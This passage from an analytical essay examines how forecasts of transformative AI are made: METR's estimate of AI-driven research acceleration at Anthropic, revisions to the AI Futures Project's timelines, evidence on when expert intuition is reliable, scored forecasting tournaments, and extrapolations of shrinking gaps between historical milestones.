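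The 4x is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and such answers have a poor record. In METR's first experiment, developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and framing. Estimates based on output also depend on assumptions. In July, METR (2026) calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would be working if they were producing eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, one standard economic formula gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. If it took 30 percent, the speedup is 1.9x. The calculation also assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before.

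Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement that falls between an experimental result he considers too low and a survey result he considers too high. He also drew on researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

The doubling time rests on less evidence. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. The gain over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. One of the company's models was unusually far above the trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo argues that if staff exaggerate by a constant factor, the growth rate is still right. He nevertheless used 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had a subjective sense that growth was slower, and deferring to them moves the date by six months.

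A broader survey gives an even slower trend. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. The excess over 1x therefore doubled about every seven months, a rate that would put the Automated Coder in early 2029. The comparison is loose because value isn't the same as coding speed. The METR staff who took part also gave the lowest estimates of any group.

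Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, one using time horizons and one using the revenue of AI companies, gave nearly the same date as the speedup method. But this agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple model before setting his own inputs.

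The final forecasts involve further judgement. Brendan Halstead's version of the full model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He felt this was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. The three forecasters used the same equations, but after such adjustments their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

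### How the dates moved

The group's forecasts have gone in both directions. After the 2028 of April 2025, Kokotajlo's date moved later as he and his colleagues built a new model, and then moved earlier three times in 2026:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
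| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Some of the April revision came from data, as newly tested models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, but another part was closer to an impression. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months on a plain exponential, or roughly a third of the change he made.

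The November revision is bigger than it looks in the table, because the milestone is harder. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a SAR before 2029. By 10 November all of them thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

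### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The biggest cause was a report from METR, whose researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

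METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, counting 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Speeding up overall progress that much takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which more productive employees don't create. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4 percent.

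The group went back through the model's simulated futures and kept only those that matched the new figure. In half of these, a SAR arrived by February 2027, three months after publication. The dates were later when the futures also had to match a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations of research skill, staff-reported productivity and the share of research tasks that AI handles mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it assumes that the model's structure is sound and only the parameters were off. The model had given what happened a probability of under 4 percent, which is some reason to doubt its structure too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw but reached no firm conclusion.

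The estimate that moved them also combines measurement and judgement, since the 1.9x comes from data but the 80 percent is METR's guess. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Using 12x as the starting point in the coding formula would put the Automated Coder only four months away.

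Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the terms of METR's access let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's researchers disagreed about some of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A reader who changes their view because of the report is therefore trusting METR's judgement, much as a survey reader trusts an expert's.

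Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported a month earlier that it saw no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. So the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research is going. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between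 June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied.

These findings can all be true, because the companies may be progressing at different speeds and only one of them has to reach a milestone for the AI Futures Project to count it. But a forecast based mainly on Anthropic's figures depends on that company's acceleration being real and continuing.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted METR's findings but changed his forecast less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement), he wrote that he had already made his major updates, and that anyone who had to make one now had probably been mistaken before. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below half and worried that some people were overreacting. He noted that with exponential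 growth, a small change in the rate of acceleration can shift the date of an event by a lot.

### What a model adds

None of these models removes intuition. Cotra's judgement set the rate of algorithmic progress, Kokotajlo's set the doubling time, and METR's guess of 80 percent contributed to the shift to 2027. But the models do require the judgements to be consistent with one another. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks. A model in which occupations consist of tasks could not produce that gap, because automating every task would automate every occupation.

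A model also helps people see which judgements are worth arguing about. They could dispute the 20x target for months and shift the date by only one season, while halving the uncertainty about today's speedup would improve the forecast far more. This only works if someone tests how much each input affects the result. Cotra let readers adjust her inputs, but the one that mattered most still got the least attention.

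Events can also count against a forecaster more clearly when the forecast states probabilities. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's model assigned a probability of less than 4 percent to a speedup that METR's estimate implied three months later, and the group published the failure along with its new dates. Someone who had only a feeling in August that AI would take over research around 2029 could have read the same report and decided it was roughly what they had expected.

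## When can intuition about a distant technology be trusted?

Even the quantitative models take their most important inputs from someone's judgement, so it matters when such judgement is reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Both think skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of earlier cases and how they turned out. This works only if the same signs tend to lead to the same results and the expert has had long practice with prompt feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, even though they may feel just as confident.

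James Shanteau had reached a similar view in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by comparing professions. Livestock judges and weather forecasters tended to be good at their jobs, while parole officers and stockbrokers tended to be bad at theirs, and Shanteau thought much of the difference lay in the tasks. Armstrong and Sotala drew on both papers for a list of the features that help experts perform well. Most of them apply to AI as follows:

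| What helps experts | Dating transformative AI | Judging next year's models |
|---|---|---|
| The task repeats | No, it arrives once | Yes, companies release several major models a year |
| Feedback | None so far | Within months |
| The problem is predictable | Unclear, since it may depend on new ideas | Partly, since some measures follow steady trends |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | No, definitions differ widely | Mostly, if the question names a test |
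| Objective analysis | Little | Test scores |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes, but the parts also need judgement | Yes |
| Decision aids | A few disputed models | Trend lines and earlier forecasts |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala thought in 2012 that only the last of these clearly favoured people who predict when AI will arrive. They considered feedback especially important, and it is where the two tasks differ most. Someone who said in 2006 that human-level AI was thirty years away still doesn't know whether that was a good forecast, and has had no chance to get better at forecasting it.

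People who forecast next year's models soon find out how accurate they were, and can learn from the correction. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had expected slower progress, and its error could still grow in the more than seven months left in the year.

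A researcher with an excellent feel for the next model could easily have none for the date of AGI. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at only some parts of their job and don't notice where their skill ends. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They add that AI researchers know the subject but have no special skill at forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and that no evidence shows how to weigh one kind of expertise against the other.

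### Fifty years away

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the sense of distance tells us almost nothing until the technology is very close, because the work never gets easier for people at the frontier. He asked on Twitter how long it takes before one computer-science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole neural-network field could once do. The most common answer was five years. Meanwhile, the leading researchers move on to whatever is barely possible with the new tools, since nobody pays them to do what a graduate could do in a week, and so their jobs feel as hard as ever.

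He also argues that when a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges from their own knowledge. Shortly before the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, Fermi could see how to build it, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was decades away. If this is right, people inside the leading project should forecast the last stage of development better than outsiders.

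Yudkowsky tested his suspicion on a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and another, also tentatively, named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that they had no model of progress behind their confident long-range view. But the Winograd forecast was good. OpenAI's GPT-2 set a record of about 71 percent in February 2019, after the two years were up, and another system passed 90 percent later that year. At least one of the experts had useful intuitions when made to think about a specific task over a short period.

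Yudkowsky's two historical cases vary in quality. The story about Wilbur Wright comes from Wright himself, who told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that he had said to his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the figure as a thousand years, as does Fred Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers. Both versions are recollections of a remark Wright made after a discouraging summer, when the brothers' glider had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and made their own tables. The remark may have been closer to a complaint than a forecast, but the episode fits Yudkowsky's account, because a better tool changed the outlook within months.

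The same website quotes a worse forecast from the *New York Times* in 1903, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The writer reasoned by analogy with evolution, starting from a guess at how long a bird with rudimentary wings would take to become a good flier. The Wrights flew two months and eight days later. Precedents from nature can make a forecast far too late as well as too early.

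The Fermi case is weaker. According to Leo Szilard's recollections, quoted in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when the physicist I. I. Rabi asked what that meant, he replied ten percent. He was estimating whether it would work at all, not when. Things with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, and Fermi soon ran experiments to find out whether this would. Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said "fifty years" a year later, which would be a much better example, but he admits he has lost the source.

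Other experts have made the opposite mistake and expected a technology too soon. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took almost forty. Simon was also judging by the tools he had. His early programs had done well on logic puzzles, and he assumed that other tasks were similar, which made them seem easier than they were. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades, and there is still no fusion power station.

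Collecting more stories about forecasts that were too early or too late won't show which mistake is more common, because our choice of cases determines which mistake we find. Suppose we pick an invention and look up what people predicted two years before it appeared. Their forecasts could be too early by at most two years but too late by any amount, so the large errors will all be on the late side. If we instead pick a technology that we are still waiting for, every forecast that has already failed was too early. To compare the two mistakes, we need forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out, including those that were about right.

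### What happens when someone keeps score

Collections of long-range forecasts that can be scored are scarce. Luke Muehlhauser looked for them while working at Open Philanthropy and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he had learned less than he had hoped from forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to score, and few included a probability. He also usually had no simple baseline for comparison, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious.

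The scores that exist depend heavily on the field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and found about 80 percent of the forecasts correct in computing and communications, but fewer than half in the other fields. In *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 and judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and higher for information technology than for technology with physical effects. These results are encouraging for forecasts about computers, but it is easier to list likely innovations correctly than to predict the date of one particular breakthrough.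 We also can't learn much about bias from Kahn and Wiener's list, because a forecast that something will arrive by 2000 can only be wrong by being too early.

Cost forecasts are a fairer test because they can be too high or too low. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with those from simple models that extended past cost trends, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' forecasts were closer, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. In almost every case, though, both methods underestimated progress.

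In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in which 169 superforecasters and experts took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. On AI, participants badly underestimated progress:

| What happened | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
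|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These four misses are closer to one miss than to four separate ones, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve over the same few years. Anyone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong on all four. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, which was a month before ChatGPT came out.

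In the same tournament, forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So these forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. In all six cases the experts in the field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Their better result on AI may partly reflect ordinary optimism about their own field.

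Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Combining forecasts into a median helped a lot, but even the medians did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute attributes part of the program's success to the many questions about quantities that change slowly. Still, Meng and colleagues likewise found that, for energy costs, experts' intuition doesn't reliably improve on an existing trend.

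The results are little help in deciding whose long-range views to believe. The institute found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk later in the century. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts in the field gave 9 percent. Only five such experts answered, according to Hadshar, and the deadline is four years away.

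The direction of revisions is another sign that recent AI forecasts have been too late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the community estimate for "truly general AI" on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Forecasters who use all the evidence they have shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. If the date keeps moving earlier, the community probably either started with too late a date or reacted too slowly to new evidence. Two revisions are weak evidence for this, however, and some forecasters, including Kokotajlo, have also moved their dates later.

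### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the institute's expert panel forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. This is much closer to forecasting a scientific breakthrough than a test score. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. To count, a solution needed credible reports from the Clay Institute. If people had found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists also had to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

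Murphy and colleagues report median answers of 10 percent for the end of 2027, 20 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts answered below about 30 percent and another quarter above 81 percent. Those with low forecasts often pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. If solutions come at random at that rate, the chance of another is about 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. The first two figures almost exactly match the panel's medians. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the experts thought AI would not speed up this kind of mathematics before the 2030s.

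About a year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone and stressed that mathematicians and AI models had worked together. The panel's question allows such collaboration.

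The question for 2027 could still resolve as "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only 2 percent because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a problem solved. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. On Mayland's reading, a proof from September 2026 can't count until late 2028. The panel's criteria mention only credible reports of a solution, so a looser reading is possible. Either way, a low forecast for 2027 could reflect a careful reading of the rules rather than a bad guess about mathematics. Such conditions also matter in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters had a median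 of December 2035.

Although one event can't refute a forecast of 20 percent, it can refute the reasons behind it, and this panel wrote its reasons down. Some experts argued that language models could not do creative mathematics of this kind at all and that success would need entirely new architectures. The first claim was wrong, whatever probability the experts who made it gave.

Many of the high forecasts relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and would show it within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland says his own forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. A different company produced the proof twenty months after the remark. In June 2025, the Clay Institute's president said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on any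 of the problems. The contrast fits Yudkowsky's claim that when a breakthrough is near, people in the leading projects can see this better than distinguished outsiders can. But heads of AI companies also have commercial reasons to sound confident, and nobody has counted how often such predictions fail.

### Steady work and sudden ideas

Armstrong and Sotala think the difficulty of a forecast depends on whether the job needs "grind" or "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as it isn't their own. Even video games, which need plenty of creative work, tend to come out without absurd delays. Armstrong and Sotala's extreme example of predictable grind is Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues add that its steady curve was partly self-fulfilling, because chip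 companies used it as a shared plan and worked to keep up with it.

Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that requires insight was the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2012, they wrote that the problem's age suggested a solution was probably not imminent, but there was little else to go on, and mathematicians seldom tried to estimate when a proof would come. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Armstrong and Sotala were right, since the proof took another fourteen years. But the state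 of number theory in 2012 would have been a poor guide to the date, because the proof also depended on progress in AI, where people were only starting to train large neural networks.

The year's results also make it harder to separate insight from laborious work. According to OpenAI figures in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), some ten thousand AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models write. Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that a customer would have paid about 22 million dollars for this. If companies can get ideas by running more agents for longer, the date of a breakthrough depends partly on computing power and money, which are much easier to forecast. It also depends on when a company decides to try. OpenAI began on 1 September because of a false rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium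 problems, and it published a week later. To predict that date in August, even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of OpenAI's models would have had to foresee the rumour.

It is less certain that the same applies to AI research. Computers can check a mathematical proof, so thousands of agents can try thousands of approaches and know when one has worked. A new idea for training AI usually needs an experiment, which may be slow and expensive. Armstrong and Sotala also noted a difference that remains even after the proof. Everyone knew exactly what was missing for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a list of the ideas that transformative AI still needs, or knows whether it needs any.

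## How are shrinking gaps between past transitions turned into a date?

Forecasters who can't list the ideas that AI still needs can look at the spacing of past breakthroughs instead. The American historian Henry Adams did this in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), where he measured progress by the world's coal output, which had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. The power of ocean steamers seemed to fit the same pattern. Halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship once a decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no such figures for earlier centuries, so he suggested slower rates of doubling and wrote that "theory may assume what it likes". He was sure the law went back to prehistory, and thought a stone arrowhead was as good evidence for it as a steam engine.

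Five years later, in an essay reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams calculated when the acceleration would end. He proposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17.5 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams called this difference negligible, but although it barely changes the length of the last phase, it moves the end date by about a century.

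His rule also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would last five years instead of seventeen. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. The rule gives an end date only because Adams stopped after four phases. Repeated square roots approach 1, so any further phases would each last a little over a year, without end.

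### A fixed fraction

Later writers mostly use a fixed fraction, which works in any unit. Suppose that each gap between milestones is a fraction r of the gap before it. After a gap of g years, the next gaps are g × r, g × r², g × r³ and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but if r is less than 1 they add up to a finite time:

time left = g × r / (1 − r).

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a simple case in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He measures how long before 2040 each transition came, in lifetimes of 80 years, and halves that interval at each step. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 2⁹ lifetimes (about 41,000 years) before 2040, and the first civilisations and writing came 2⁶ lifetimes (about 5,100 years) before it. When r is one half, the time left until the final date always equals the last gap.

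Writers on the subject call the end date a singularity, after the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. The calculation uses no information about AI, so treating the end date as the arrival of transformative AI requires a further assumption, such as that only machines could produce milestones so quickly.

Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which also includes the first stone tools, shows the same pattern. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the time by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil, who made the chart famous, replied that nobody can validly extend such a plot, and that it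 shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He bases his own date for the singularity, 2045, on trends in computing, though others have used the chart's data to calculate a date.

### A worked example

Much of the data comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist by training. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists of important events, with a total of 302 dates. The sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and the thirteenth list was Modis's own. He grouped the dates into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

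Four of these transitions illustrate the calculation: the Renaissance and printing (1461, the average date of a cluster of events), the Industrial Revolution (1775), modern physics with the car and the aeroplane (1900), and nuclear energy with the transistor and DNA (1950). The gaps between them are 314, 125 and 50 years, each about 0.4 times the one before. If the gaps keep shrinking at that rate, those after 1950 add up to 50 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 33 years, so the series ends in 1983.

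Small changes to the list of transitions change that date a lot. In the table below, r is the geometric mean of the ratios between successive gaps.

| Milestones | r | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1461, 1775, 1900, 1950 | 0.40 | 1983 |
| The same, without modern physics (1900) | 0.56 | 2170 |
| The first four, plus the Internet and the human genome (1995) | 0.52 | 2044 |
| The same, but with the fifth milestone in 1991 | 0.51 | 2033 |
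| The first four, plus 1995 and AI (2023) | 0.55 | 2057 |
| The first four, plus AI (2023) but not the Internet | 0.61 | 2140 |

Leaving out one event shifts the projected date by 187 years, and moving the last event by four years shifts it by eleven. The date also gets later as events are added. A calculation made in the 1950s would have given 1983, while adding the Internet gives 2044 and adding AI as well gives 2057. If the milestones were converging on a fixed date, each new one should leave that date roughly unchanged.

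### Fits to the whole list

A longer list might be expected to give a steadier answer. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to all of Modis's milestones except the Big Bang, and to a second list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. He took the rate of change to be one divided by the gap to the next milestone and fitted this equation:

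rate at time t = C / (end date − t).

For Modis's list, C is 2.054 and the end date is 2029. For Panov's, C is 1.886 and the end date is 2027. A value of C near 2 means that each milestone comes about halfway between the previous one and the end date, much as in Schmidhuber's scheme. Panov himself had calculated in 2003 that each phase was 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the series would end in 2004. Korotayev points out that these calculations don't agree on the middle of this century, contrary to Akop Nazaretyan's claim.

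Korotayev was sceptical of both lists until he saw how well the equation fitted them. The equation accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in each list, even though the two compilers used no common sources and only one milestone has nearly the same name and date in both.

The close fit is poor evidence for the end date, however, because the expected gaps between old milestones hardly depend on it. Moving the end from 2029 to 2129 changes the expected gap after the Cambrian explosion by less than one part in a million and the gap after the invention of writing by 2 percent, but it more than doubles the gap after 1950. So nearly all the information about the date comes from the last few entries, which are the weakest part of the data. Of the other twelve lists Modis used, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought its calendar format distorted the dates, so he had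 to rely on his own.

Starting from the Internet in 1995, the equation also predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, which we can now check. The deep-learning results of 2012 and the large language models of 2020 could count as the first two, but few people would rank both with the Industrial Revolution. Modis counts only one new milestone since 1995, the arrival of AI in 2023.

Korotayev doesn't expect change to become infinitely fast either. He thinks the date marks roughly when acceleration gives way to a slowdown, and that the slowdown has already begun. His precedent is a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted the same kind of curve to world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve had matched population growth well for centuries, but growth began to drop below it in the early 1970s. By 2020 the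 formula gave a population of about 31 billion, while the actual figure was under eight billion.

### Is it an S-curve?

Modis also expects a slowdown. He prefers a logistic curve, or S-curve, in which growth depends on how much has already happened and how much is left before a ceiling. The curve looks exponential at first, is steepest in the middle and then flattens out. In 2002 he fitted both an S-curve and an exponential curve to his milestones and reported a confidence level of 70 percent for the S-curve and 30 percent for the exponential.

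The exponential curve predicted that the next three milestones would arrive after gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years, and that all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. The S-curve predicted gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis counted from the last milestone in 1995 and noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which he had seen. The S-curve had predicted one in about 2033. He has since accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years before the S-curve's date and fifteen years after the exponential's first.

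Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a shorter list of fourteen milestones, from the control of fire to AI. He expects the next cluster in about 2050, probably including bioengineering and quantum computing, and smaller additions after that. His 2002 fit put the peak at about 1990, while the new one puts it between the Internet and AI, or about 2015 by interpolation. The peak has moved later and stayed close to the time of writing, just as the end dates in the worked example moved later when the list grew.

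Modis's general argument is stronger than this particular fit. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that everything that grows exponentially is actually following an S-curve, because something eventually runs short. He calculates that the two are hard to tell apart until growth has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling. The ceiling still has to be estimated, and some of his own estimates were far too low. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population, but by 2024 about two thirds of the world was online.

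Even if he is right about the slowdown, transformative AI isn't necessarily far away. The S-curve describes only how often major milestones arrive, so the next one could still be transformative AI.

### Are the events really getting closer together?

All these calculations assume that the milestones are about equally important. If compilers divide the recent past more finely than the distant past, the gaps will shrink even if the pace of change never varied. Modis answers that he used only the most important events, which should make them roughly comparable, and that he drew on many independent authors. But he defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all milestones are equally important, so the gaps are his only measure of how much complexity recent events added. His definition also means that nobody could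 know the importance of the Internet until another milestone of the same rank had occurred.

Individual compilers divide the past differently. Boyer's last four events are writing, the scientific method, the population explosion and the modern understanding of nature, which Modis dated to 5,000, 500, 200 and 100 years ago. The formula gives this series an end date of about 1918. The museum's list finishes with writing, the pyramids and Columbus. Its last gap is longer than the one before, so the formula gives no end date.

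Schmidhuber raises a deeper doubt about his own calculation in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007). He suggests that people and history books may give the same amount of space to longer and longer stretches of the past, and that this may be why there has never been a shortage of prophets who think the end is near. If someone lists one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago, the gaps are 900 and 90 years. The ratio r is then 0.1, and the time left after the second gap is 90 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 10 years. Since the last event happened 10 years ago, the series ends today. A list made the same way in 1500 would have given an end date of 1500.

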